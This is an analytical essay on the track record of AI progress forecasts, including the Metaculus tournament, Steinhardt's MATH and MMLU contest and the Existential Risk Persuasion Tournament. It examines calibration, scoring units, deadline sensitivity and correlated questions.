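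Overconfidence also makes a single surprise weaker evidence about the pace of progress. If a forecast is well calibrated, a benchmark score has a one-in-four chance of landing in its top quarter, so a score there is a mild reason to think that progress has sped up. When seven outcomes in eight land in one of the outer quarters, as they did here, such a score is close to routine. A headline that AI has beaten the forecasters on some test is therefore weak evidence of faster progress unless those forecasters have a record of well-calibrated ranges.

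### When "faster" and "less safe" come apart

The researcher set the direction of each numeric question by hand, and treated results that suggested slower progress as equivalent to results that were good for AI safety. The two often go together, since slower progress leaves more time for precautions. They conflict on questions about robustness, such as how well the best image classifier will handle pictures altered to fool it. A score above the forecast means that the technology has advanced faster than expected and that systems are harder to trick. Under the merged coding, a scorer could mark this result as fast because of the pace, or group it with the slow results because it is good for safety.

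Reversing one question changes the split from eight–eight to nine–seven, which hardly matters. But a scorer who reversed five slow results would get 13 fast and 3 slow, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 2% of the time. Reversing questions doesn't affect the finding of overconfidence, because it moves an outcome from, for example, the 90th percentile to the 10th, and both are outside the middle half. The numeric questions give weaker statistical evidence about direction than about overconfidence, and the result about direction depends more on the scorer's judgement.

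### Open Philanthropy's tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, commissioned a tournament of AI forecasts on Metaculus, with prize money to encourage careful answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The forecasts covered periods from six months to more than six years. He used Metaculus' own weighted aggregate from when each question closed, which was later than the point used in the 2021 analysis. His coding was also simpler. He considered only whether a higher number meant faster progress, and reversed the scale where it did not, as with questions on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text.

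The 69 questions taken together showed no sign of bias. Prieto used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, to compare the outcomes' percentiles with an even spread, and found no significant difference. The individual categories looked quite different from the total.

| Category | Typical question | Outcome against forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning test | Faster |
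| Computing power | Top chip performance per dollar | Slower |
| Publications | New preprints in a subfield by a date | Slower |
| Economic indicators | Market value of a technology company | Slightly slower, within chance |

A regression found a statistically significant gap between benchmarks and each of the other categories, although by a second method the confidence intervals for benchmarks and economic indicators overlapped slightly. The neutral result for the whole tournament therefore depends on its mix of questions. A larger share of benchmark questions would have shifted it towards faster progress than predicted, and a smaller share towards slower.

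Prieto notes that the pattern fits AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag behind. He doubts this reading, mostly because the categories that showed slow progress are poor measures of AI. Some questions on computing power concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mainly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. Counts of preprints over six months may depend on conference deadlines. In a later discussion, he attributed the largest misses on computing power to expensive graphics chips, which he blamed on supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The 2021 analysis had found a similar price shock among its numeric questions. Both shocks count as slow progress, although they are weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

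Giving the doubtful categories less weight would change the tournament's overall result from neutral to "faster than forecast". The argument for doing so is reasonable, but Prieto made it after seeing the results, and a critic could just as easily argue that benchmarks overstate AI progress and that economic indicators deserve more weight. He thought there was about an 80% chance that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but he did not assume this would continue, because forecasters may have learned from it. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

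### How far the optimistic forecasts missed

When progress was slower than the median forecast, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts were calibrated, only one in five of these outcomes would fall below the 10th percentile. Prieto looked for near misses, such as a record-breaking paper that came out a day too late, and found none among the biggest surprises.

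This finding seems at odds with the overall test, which the forecasts passed. If about half of the 69 outcomes were slower than the median forecast, at least 17 or 18 of them fell in the slowest tenth of the distribution, where a calibrated forecaster would expect seven. That many would almost never occur by chance. Yet the excess produces a gap of only about 16 percentage points between the observed and expected cumulative curves, which is about the smallest gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect with 69 questions. The test can detect many kinds of departure from an even spread but is not very sensitive to any one of them, so passing it is only weak evidence that the forecasts were well calibrated.

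The tournament forecasts were most likely overconfident, like those on the 2021 numeric questions, at least in giving too little probability to slow progress. Averaging the errors in raw units would exaggerate the slowness, because a few such misses would dominate the average.

### Why the tournament's scores are hard to compare

Prieto measured accuracy with the log score. For a numeric question, Metaculus compares the probability density that the forecast puts on the actual outcome, f(x), with the density u of a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range:

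score = log₂(f(x)/u)

Higher scores are better, and zero means the forecast was no more useful than the even spread. Each extra point means the forecaster put twice as much probability density on the actual outcome. The last column of the table converts the average scores into the ratio of the forecast's density to the even spread's.

| Question set | Average log score | Density on the outcome, relative to an even spread |
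|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's tournament, 69 questions | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| Earlier Metaculus AI series, 11 numeric questions | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| All resolved numeric questions on Metaculus | 2.17 | 4.5 times |

The earlier series ran in late 2019 and early 2020, and its forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Prieto found no bias in its 34 resolved questions, though there were too few to check each category. On the 23 yes/no questions, the forecasters seemed too cautious, if anything. His point estimate implies that events given a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, but the confidence interval just includes perfect calibration.

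The log score depends on the question as well as on the forecaster. If the question's author doubles the permitted range, u halves and the same forecast scores one point more, which is almost the whole difference between the two tournaments. The difference is therefore not evidence that the experts in the earlier series were much better forecasters, or that prize money does not help.

Some questions also leave little room for skill. A Metaculus employee who commented on the analysis gave the example of the sum of two dice. Someone who knows the exact odds beats an even spread over the 11 possible totals only two times out of three, and this perfect forecast scores only 0.19 on average. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the even spread, slightly more than the perfect dice forecast would. How good 0.70 is depends on how predictable the 69 quantities were, which nobody knows.

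Many of the tournament's questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so the final forecasts were made further in advance than most. The employee suggested averaging each question's score over its lifetime instead, and Prieto agreed that the difference in horizons was an important caveat.

Within the tournament, however, he found no relation between the log score and the time from closing to resolution, whether or not he allowed for the category. His confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to +0.002 per unit of time, so if the unit is a day, the score could still fall by 0.7 over a year, as much as the tournament's average score. The number of forecasters made no detectable difference either, but each question had 25 to 100 of them, so an extra person probably added little.

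Larger samples of AI questions have the same problem. Metaculus scored all 152 AI questions that had resolved by early 2023 and found, according to Prieto, that its forecasts clearly beat chance but did worse than its average across all subjects. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it. The samples also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had covered different questions.

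### A million forecasts on four platforms

A far larger sample became available in 2026, when a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a study in *PNAS* covering 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The data span ten years and twelve subject areas, including technology. According to the abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, adds that the forecasts become calibrated early, when information is still scarce.

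Technology was one of the exceptions. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms gave too high a probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low a probability to events connected with elections. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so they can disappear from the result for the whole million.

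The direction matches the 2021 yes/no questions, where 11 events happened instead of the expected 17.5. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because AI is one part of technology and a Yes does not always mean progress. For example, a market on whether a government will ban an app could count as technology. But the result suggests that the question format affects the verdict. Forecasters can be too optimistic about whether a particular event will happen by a deadline, since someone has to attempt it, finish in time and document it as the rules require. The same forecasters can be too pessimistic about how high the best benchmark score will go. A scorecard would then tend to show AI behind expectations if it used mostly yes/no questions, and ahead if it used mostly benchmark scores.

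## Four machine learning benchmarks forecast for 2022 and 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Four of the six questions were about benchmark scores. For each benchmark, contestants gave a probability distribution for the best published score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool across the four years, or about $20 per person for each date with 60 to 70 participants.

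MATH contains 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. In *Import AI 240*, Clark (2021) described it as a dataset that language models of the time couldn't solve. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high school, university and professional exams in 57 subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests how well image classifiers recognise pictures altered to fool them.

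| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | Above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | Above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Inside |

The crowd still did better than some well-informed people would have. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress on MATH the crowd expected, and he believed that most researchers expected even less than he did, though few had written down a forecast. Eli Lifland, a contestant also more pessimistic than the crowd, finished 70th of 146 in the first round, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*.

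### Points, log-odds and the forecasters' own ranges

The average miss is +11.6 percentage points, mostly because of MATH. Without MATH the average is +3.0, and the median of all four benchmarks is +6.4. All three figures indicate faster progress than forecast, but a reader could fairly describe the first as "much faster" and the second as "slightly faster".

Percentage points also have a problem of their own. They treat a rise from 50% to 51% as equal to a rise from 98% to 99%, although the first removes one error in fifty and the second removes half of all remaining errors. Similarly, a system that goes from 1% to 2% has doubled the number of problems it can solve. Log-odds correct for this by stretching both ends of the scale. For a score p, written as a fraction,

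log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the miss is the log-odds of the result minus the log-odds of the forecast. On this scale the step from 50% to 51% is worth 0.04, and the step from 98% to 99% is worth 0.70.

Rough figures on computing power suggest that log-odds is a fairer scale than percentage points for MMLU. A reader's comment under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists the computation used to train three language models, which scored 28%, 70% and 86%. Each tenfold increase in computation came with a gain of about 18 points between the first and second models, but only about 9 between the second and third. In log-odds, the gains per tenfold increase are 0.76 and 0.57, which are much closer together.

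| Summary of the four misses | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +11.6 | +0.58 |
| Average without MATH | +3.0 | +0.13 |
| Median | +6.4 | +0.28 |

Measuring the misses in log-odds instead of percentage points slightly raises MATH's share of the total absolute miss, from 70% to 72%, because the MATH forecast was near the bottom of the scale, where each percentage point changes the log-odds more. MMLU arguably needs a further adjustment, since random guessing scores about 25%. Counting that score as zero increases the MMLU miss from 0.44 to 0.56 in log-odds.

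Neither unit accounts for how sure the forecasters were. A scorer can include this by dividing each miss by the distance from the median forecast to the edge of the forecast's interval on the side where the result fell. According to Planned Obsolescence, forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. If 20% is taken as the upper edge, that edge was 7.3 points above the median and the result was about five times as far above it, giving a ratio of about 5. The ratio for MMLU is above 1, and the ratios for the other two benchmarks are below 1 in absolute value.

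On the percentile scale, a result above a central 90% interval has a signed surprise between +0.9 and +1. The average surprise is therefore between +0.23 and +0.73 for all four results, and between 0 and +0.63 for the three without MATH. Every value in the first range means progress was faster than predicted, but without MATH the average surprise could be zero.

If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, two or more of the four results would exceed their forecast intervals about 1.4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models.

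Hypermind's interface may partly explain the misses, because it limited how wide a distribution some contestants could enter. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without that limit, but he did not think the limit explained his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, which the group made using a tool without the limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

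The choice of unit depends on what the reader wants to know. Points show the practical difference, such as how many more competition problems the best system could solve. Log-odds are better for comparing the size of advances on tests where systems start from very different scores. The forecasters' own spread is the right unit for judging whether they should have been surprised, but it makes a miss look larger when they are overconfident.

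Forecast error can also be measured in time. The crowd had forecast MATH scores of 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the 2022 result came almost three years early. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the date for which the crowd had forecast 52%.

### The second year

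In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with those of Hypermind and Metaculus. By the deadline, the best eligible scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

| Forecaster | MATH forecast | Miss | MMLU forecast | Miss | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 | +9.7 |
| Metaculus | 74% | −4.4 | 83% | +3.4 | −0.5 |
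| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 | +0.5 |

Progress was clearly faster than Hypermind's forecasters expected and about as fast as the other two expected. The average errors near zero come from misses in opposite directions cancelling out, but the individual misses were also modest. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was very surprising.

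In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) explains why Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low even at the time. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of MMLU, Chinchilla scored 54.9%, while Google's Minerva, which had set the MATH record, scored 75.0%. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would have given 74.2%, above Hypermind's median for a year later.

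The choice of unit matters near the top of the scale. The second MMLU miss was a third larger than the 2022 miss in points but twice as large in log-odds (0.88 against 0.44).

Steinhardt tried several ways to forecast the MATH score. Extending the past rate of 2.9 points a month gave 85.1%. He noted that benchmark scores often jump and then improve more slowly, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier rate, which gave 71%. The actual result was within two points of the 71% forecast. Although the huge surprise of 2022 was a good reason to raise the forecast level, it was therefore a poor guide to how much MATH scores would rise over the next year.

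Whether progress on MATH was faster or slower than forecast also depended on which systems were eligible. The paper that set the 2023 record included a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points, but that version was trained on data the rules did not allow. Counting it would have put the score near 80%, and progress would have been faster than Metaculus and Steinhardt predicted instead of slower. Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of ambiguous cases, which he called "a bit sketchy", although his forecast missed whether or not this result counted.

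### Capabilities and robustness

Steinhardt concluded from the four 2022 results that progress on capabilities had been significantly faster than forecast and progress on robustness somewhat slower, a combination he found worrying. Results on the three capability benchmarks averaged 16.8 points above forecast, and the result on the robustness benchmark was 3.8 points below. He did not combine the four results into one figure.

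The advances behind the MATH result were specific to language models. Google trained Minerva on more mathematical text, prompted it to write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. None of this makes an image classifier harder to fool. If different things drive the two kinds of score, there is a good argument for keeping them separate rather than offsetting one against the other.

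The capability and robustness results also mean different things for safety, where a shortfall in robustness does not make up for a leap in capabilities. Yet including the robustness shortfall lowers the average miss from +16.8 to +11.6, which makes the results look less alarming. If every result that was worse for safety than forecast were scored as positive, with faster capabilities counted as worse, all four would be positive and average +13.5. The robustness result therefore slightly offsets the other three as a measure of pace, but adds slightly to the safety problem.

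The main objection is that there is little evidence for the contrast. Only one question covered robustness, and the result was less than four points from the forecast and inside the forecasters' 90% interval. The forecasters may have been about right on robustness, and the result can't support a general claim that safety research is falling behind.

The grouping may also owe something to the results. Bounded Regret's *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), the post on Steinhardt's blog that described the contest, counted all four benchmarks as questions about future capabilities. He did not invent the distinction afterwards, since adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness by design. But he could have divided the questions in other ways, and one of them fits the outcomes better:

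| Way of dividing the questions | Groups | Average miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| By purpose | Capabilities (3) | +16.8 |
| | Robustness (1) | −3.8 |
| By type of input | Language (2) | +24.0 |
| | Images and video (2) | −0.8 |

Performance was far above forecast on both language benchmarks and close to forecast on both vision benchmarks. The contest had no robustness test for language models, so nobody can tell from these results whether adversarial CIFAR-10 lagged because it tests robustness or because it uses images. Steinhardt's review of the second year covered only MATH and MMLU, so it did not test either explanation.

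Reporting the two figures separately is still better than reporting only their average, because readers can calculate the average themselves but can't recover the figures from it. The stronger conclusion that robustness is advancing more slowly than people expect would require several robustness questions, grouped before the results were known.

### A result published on the deadline

Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the questions resolved, apparently by coincidence. If the questions had resolved a day earlier, the best score would have been about 6.9%, well below the forecast of 12.7%, and progress on MATH would have counted as slower than predicted.

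The next table shows how that day affects the verdict. The last column uses the average MATH score over the three months on either side of the deadline, assuming the best score was 6.9% for half that time and 50.3% for the other half. The other three scores stay the same throughout.

| Measure | Deadline 29 June | Deadline 30 June | Six-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 6.9% | 50.3% | 28.6% |
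| Average miss, points | +0.8 | +11.6 | +6.2 |
| Median miss, points | −0.8 | +6.4 | +6.4 |
| Average miss, log-odds | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.35 |
| Fast and slow results | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

With the earlier deadline, progress would have looked about as fast as forecast, and whether it looked slightly faster or slower would have depended on the measure. The median usually limits the effect of an extreme result, but it doesn't here, because MATH would have moved from the highest of the four misses to the lowest.

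This sensitivity arises because a benchmark record stays flat until someone publishes a better result, then jumps, while the underlying ability may have improved more gradually. Minerva must have existed before Google announced it, so AI systems were not seven times better at mathematics on 30 June than on 29 June. A forecaster could have judged the technology well and still made a large error because a company released a paper a day sooner or later.

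Averaging scores over nearby dates makes the exact day matter much less. If Google had published a week later, the six-month average would have fallen by less than two points, while the score on the deadline would have fallen by more than 43. The main finding still holds, because the average of 28.6% is far above 20%, which forecasters thought the score was extremely unlikely to exceed. However, the forecast error on MATH falls from 37.6 points to 15.9.

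Ideally, the scorer should compare that average with a forecast of the same average. Contestants forecast only the score on 30 June each year, but their path from 6.9% in 2021 through 12.7% in 2022 to 21% in 2023 was fairly smooth, so 12.7% is a reasonable substitute. The length of the window also affects the average. MMLU's record rose from 60.0% to 67.5% on 29 March 2022, just before this window opens. A full year centred on the deadline would include almost three months at the lower score, as well as any records set in the autumn. The scorer should therefore fix the window before the results are known, and can't give a verdict until it closes.

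## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It was larger than Steinhardt's tournament, whose forecasters were learning that summer that their MATH forecasts had been far off. The new tournament's 172 questions also covered MATH, along with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI or one of the other risks.

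Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good rationales as well as accuracy. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. The two groups' forecasts therefore stayed far enough apart to compare when scoring them.

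By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In the headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), Vox said of the AI forecasts, "They were all wrong." The institute led its own announcement with a different result, that superforecasters and experts had performed equally well overall.

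### Why the two groups came out equal

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the accuracy of superforecasters with that of experts answering questions in their own field. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th on a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

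Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions do little to distinguish between good forecasters. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. A few dozen results like these can obscure a large difference on a handful of harder questions.

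Combining the forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not trend extrapolation.

Overall accuracy in the tournament is not a reliable measure of how well a method predicts AI progress. The no-change rule, which predicts no progress at all, outscored individual forecasters across the full set of questions. But the best MATH score was 50.3% during the tournament, and Barnett's parallel Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% at the end of 2024, so the rule would have missed by more than 44 points on that question.

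### The AI questions

The institute singles out four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests how well a system understands long passages. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome and the resulting signed surprise.

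| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Surprise, superforecasters | Surprise, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | +0.81 | +0.57 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | +0.86 | +0.50 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | +0.60 | +0.13 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | +0.95 | +0.83 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | +0.81 | +0.51 |

The averages, 9.7% and 24.6%, match the ones the institute published. A forecast spread over many possible scores gives almost no probability to any exact one, so the benchmark figures are presumably the probabilities given to a score at least as high as the one achieved. A calibrated forecaster would average 50% on that measure, so the averages should not be compared with 100%. The experts barely missed on QuALITY, at 43.5%, but the superforecasters missed badly on MMLU, at 7.2%.

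The olympiad figure also needs separate treatment because forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if the medal came early. Leaving out this figure raises the averages to 12.2% and 30.0%, and lowers the average surprises to +0.76 and +0.40.

But leaving out the gold medal question discards a real miss. It is fairer to score every date question at the same cut-off, including those still open, which is also the correction that suits the 2016 milestones. The gold medal then adds 0.98 for superforecasters, and cancelling that would take about 42 unmet milestones with the same 2.3% probability. For experts, at 8.6%, it would take about 11. The tournament had other AI date questions, such as when an AI-written book would become a *New York Times* bestseller, but far fewer than 42. Early resolution therefore explains little of the superforecasters'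 miss.

How badly the experts missed on MATH depends on how their forecasts are combined. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the AI experts' forecast for 2024 as a median of 80% with a 95th percentile of 95%. If the tournament's question resolved near Metaculus' 94.8%, the result was almost exactly at the 95th percentile, which implies a probability of about 5% for a score that high, instead of 21.4%. Averaging may explain the difference. If three experts gave probabilities of 2%, 4% and 58%, their mean would be 21% and their median 4%, so a few very optimistic experts can make a result look only mildly surprising for the whole group. The tournament's question may also have resolved at a lower score, since questions about MATH differed over whether a system could use a calculator.

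The superforecasters' record on MATH looks worse given how they reached their final forecasts. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only five points above the score Google's Minerva had just set. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had already heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts by the final stage, and at least one participant cited the 2021 benchmark contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters' final forecasts were still well below the experts'.

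Some of the relevant progress was already complete but unpublished. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's post had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters therefore missed on MMLU partly because they failed to guess what a lab had already built. They still misjudged the pace of progress, but those without inside contacts had little chance of avoiding that error.

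A year before the tournament's benchmark questions resolved, Steinhardt ranked its AI experts above its superforecasters, using Metaculus' updated forecast as a stand-in for the result. The final scores support his ranking. Todd likewise finds that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did over the 18 months to October 2026.

### AI alone and all 38 questions

On climate technology, progress was slower than both groups forecast.

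| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters came closer on both of these questions, and experts came closer on all four AI questions. This could be because superforecasters tended to expect less change. They gave lower estimates than experts on most questions, according to Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI timelines, written with the institute. This made them less accurate where technology advanced quickly and more accurate where it stalled. These differences offset each other in a single score for overall accuracy, which probably contributed to the finding of parity.

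The tournament's "experts" were different people in different subjects. AI specialists were too cautious about AI, while climate specialists were too optimistic about climate technology. Describing experts in general as well calibrated or unbiased would therefore be wrong about both groups.

The next table estimates the effect on a verdict about pace. The institute gives only medians for hydrogen and carbon capture, but both results were slower than forecast, so each signed surprise lies between −1 and 0. The table's last row assumes that the other 32 questions came out, on average, exactly as forecast.

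| Questions counted | Net surprise, superforecasters | Net surprise, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI questions | +0.81 | +0.51 |
| AI and climate technology, six questions | +0.20 to +0.54 | 0.00 to +0.34 |
| All 38 | +0.03 to +0.08 | 0.00 to +0.05 |

The combined result for all 38 questions suggests that progress was about as fast as forecast. Chance variation in the other 32 could shift the average by almost 0.09 even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so a reader who saw only the combined result could not tell that anything unusual had happened in AI.

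The total isn't even a meaningful measure of pace, because many of the 38 questions have no outcome that would indicate faster or slower progress. For example, a country not using a nuclear weapon doesn't mean that technology is progressing slowly. Such questions belong in a test of forecasting accuracy, but in an average of signed errors they only dilute the questions that do measure progress.

Pooling AI with climate technology is more defensible, since both involve progress in the ordinary sense. The pooled result would help show whether forecasters expect too much of new technology in general, though results on the six questions suggest no simple answer. It would be a poor substitute for a result on AI alone, because the price of hydrogen has almost no bearing on how fast language models improve.

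### Correlated questions

All four AI outcomes were faster than both groups forecast, but they all depended on the improvement of language models, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. GPT-4 set the 2023 records on both MATH and MMLU, with extra training for MATH and none for MMLU. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to predict too little progress on every question in the table.

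The effective number of questions measures how much information is left after allowing for this. Suppose there are n questions, the surprise on each has variance σ², and every pair of surprises has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent questions has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

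With n = 4 and r = 0.6, this is 4/2.8, so the four AI questions give about as much information on the pace of progress as 1.4 independent questions would. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, as the next table shows.

| Correlation between questions | 4 questions | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
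| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r, however many a scorer adds. If r were 0.6, a scorecard with a hundred language-model benchmarks would count as fewer than two independent questions.

The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and four outcomes are far too few to estimate it. The relevant correlation is between forecast errors, and it can be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. In 2023, one of GPT-4's two records was above Steinhardt's forecast and the other was below, which is evidence against a correlation close to 1. A correlation near zero is also hard to believe, because a single model can set two records within months.

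If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, all four outcomes would be faster than the median forecast one time in 16, or about 6%. With a correlation of 0.6 and normally distributed errors, this would happen about 23% of the time. Fast outcomes on every AI question are therefore unremarkable when the questions are correlated, and they aren't strong evidence of a general bias.

The size of the misses is more informative than their shared direction. For calibrated forecasts on four questions, the typical chance error in the average surprise is 0.29 if the questions are independent and 0.48 if their correlation is 0.6. The experts' average of +0.51 is 1.8 times the typical error under independence but only 1.1 times with the correlation, which chance could easily produce. The superforecasters' average of +0.81 is 2.8 times the typical error under independence and 1.7 times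 with the correlation. That is still decent evidence that they underestimated AI, but much weaker than if the questions were independent. The two groups' misses don't confirm each other, because both groups were forecasting the same four outcomes.

None of this excuses the forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and it happened. But because the four questions are correlated, they are good evidence only that forecasters were too cautious about language models taking tests between 2022 and 2025. They are poor evidence about whether the same people were also too cautious about robots, company revenue or the dangers of AI.

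### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

The tournament's main purpose was to improve forecasts that nobody can check for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, had argued that debates about the long term stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. One obvious way to weigh them is by forecasters' short-run accuracy. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, and says that knowing which kinds of forecaster do best is a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts.

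Such a weighting matters a lot here because the groups disagreed enormously about the long run. The forecasts below come from two summaries that Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
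| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists | 1% | 9% |
| Date of the first "advanced AI" system | 2060 | 2046 |

The argument for siding with the experts is that they were closer than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, expected advanced AI sooner, and thought it more dangerous. Perhaps, then, their long-run forecasts deserve more weight too. If the trait that made superforecasters underestimate progress on MATH also made them underestimate the risk of extinction, that risk is several times higher than they think.

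The institute's data do not support that step. The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of the risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result also undercuts an argument for trusting the less worried forecasters. Because forecasts for 2100 can't yet be checked, the tournament rewarded long-run answers by reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other forecasters will say. Those who did best at this had lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar suggested that if reciprocal scores track real accuracy, the low estimates deserve more weight. But that top fifth was just five people,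 and the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters. Real accuracy on 38 questions has no clear relation to views on risk, so the case for trusting either the more or the less worried forecasters looks equally weak.

A correlation of about zero does not rule out a modest relation, because with 169 people chance alone can produce values up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy score also distinguishes poorly between forecasters, since it is dominated by questions that nearly everyone got right. It may also hide a relation specific to AI. Someone who expected rapid change in everything would have done well on AI, badly on climate technology, and about average overall. If such people also tend to worry about AI, a score based on AI questions alone might have shown a relation that cancels out in the overall score. However, four correlated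 questions are too few to measure each person's skill at forecasting AI, so an AI-only score would be very noisy.

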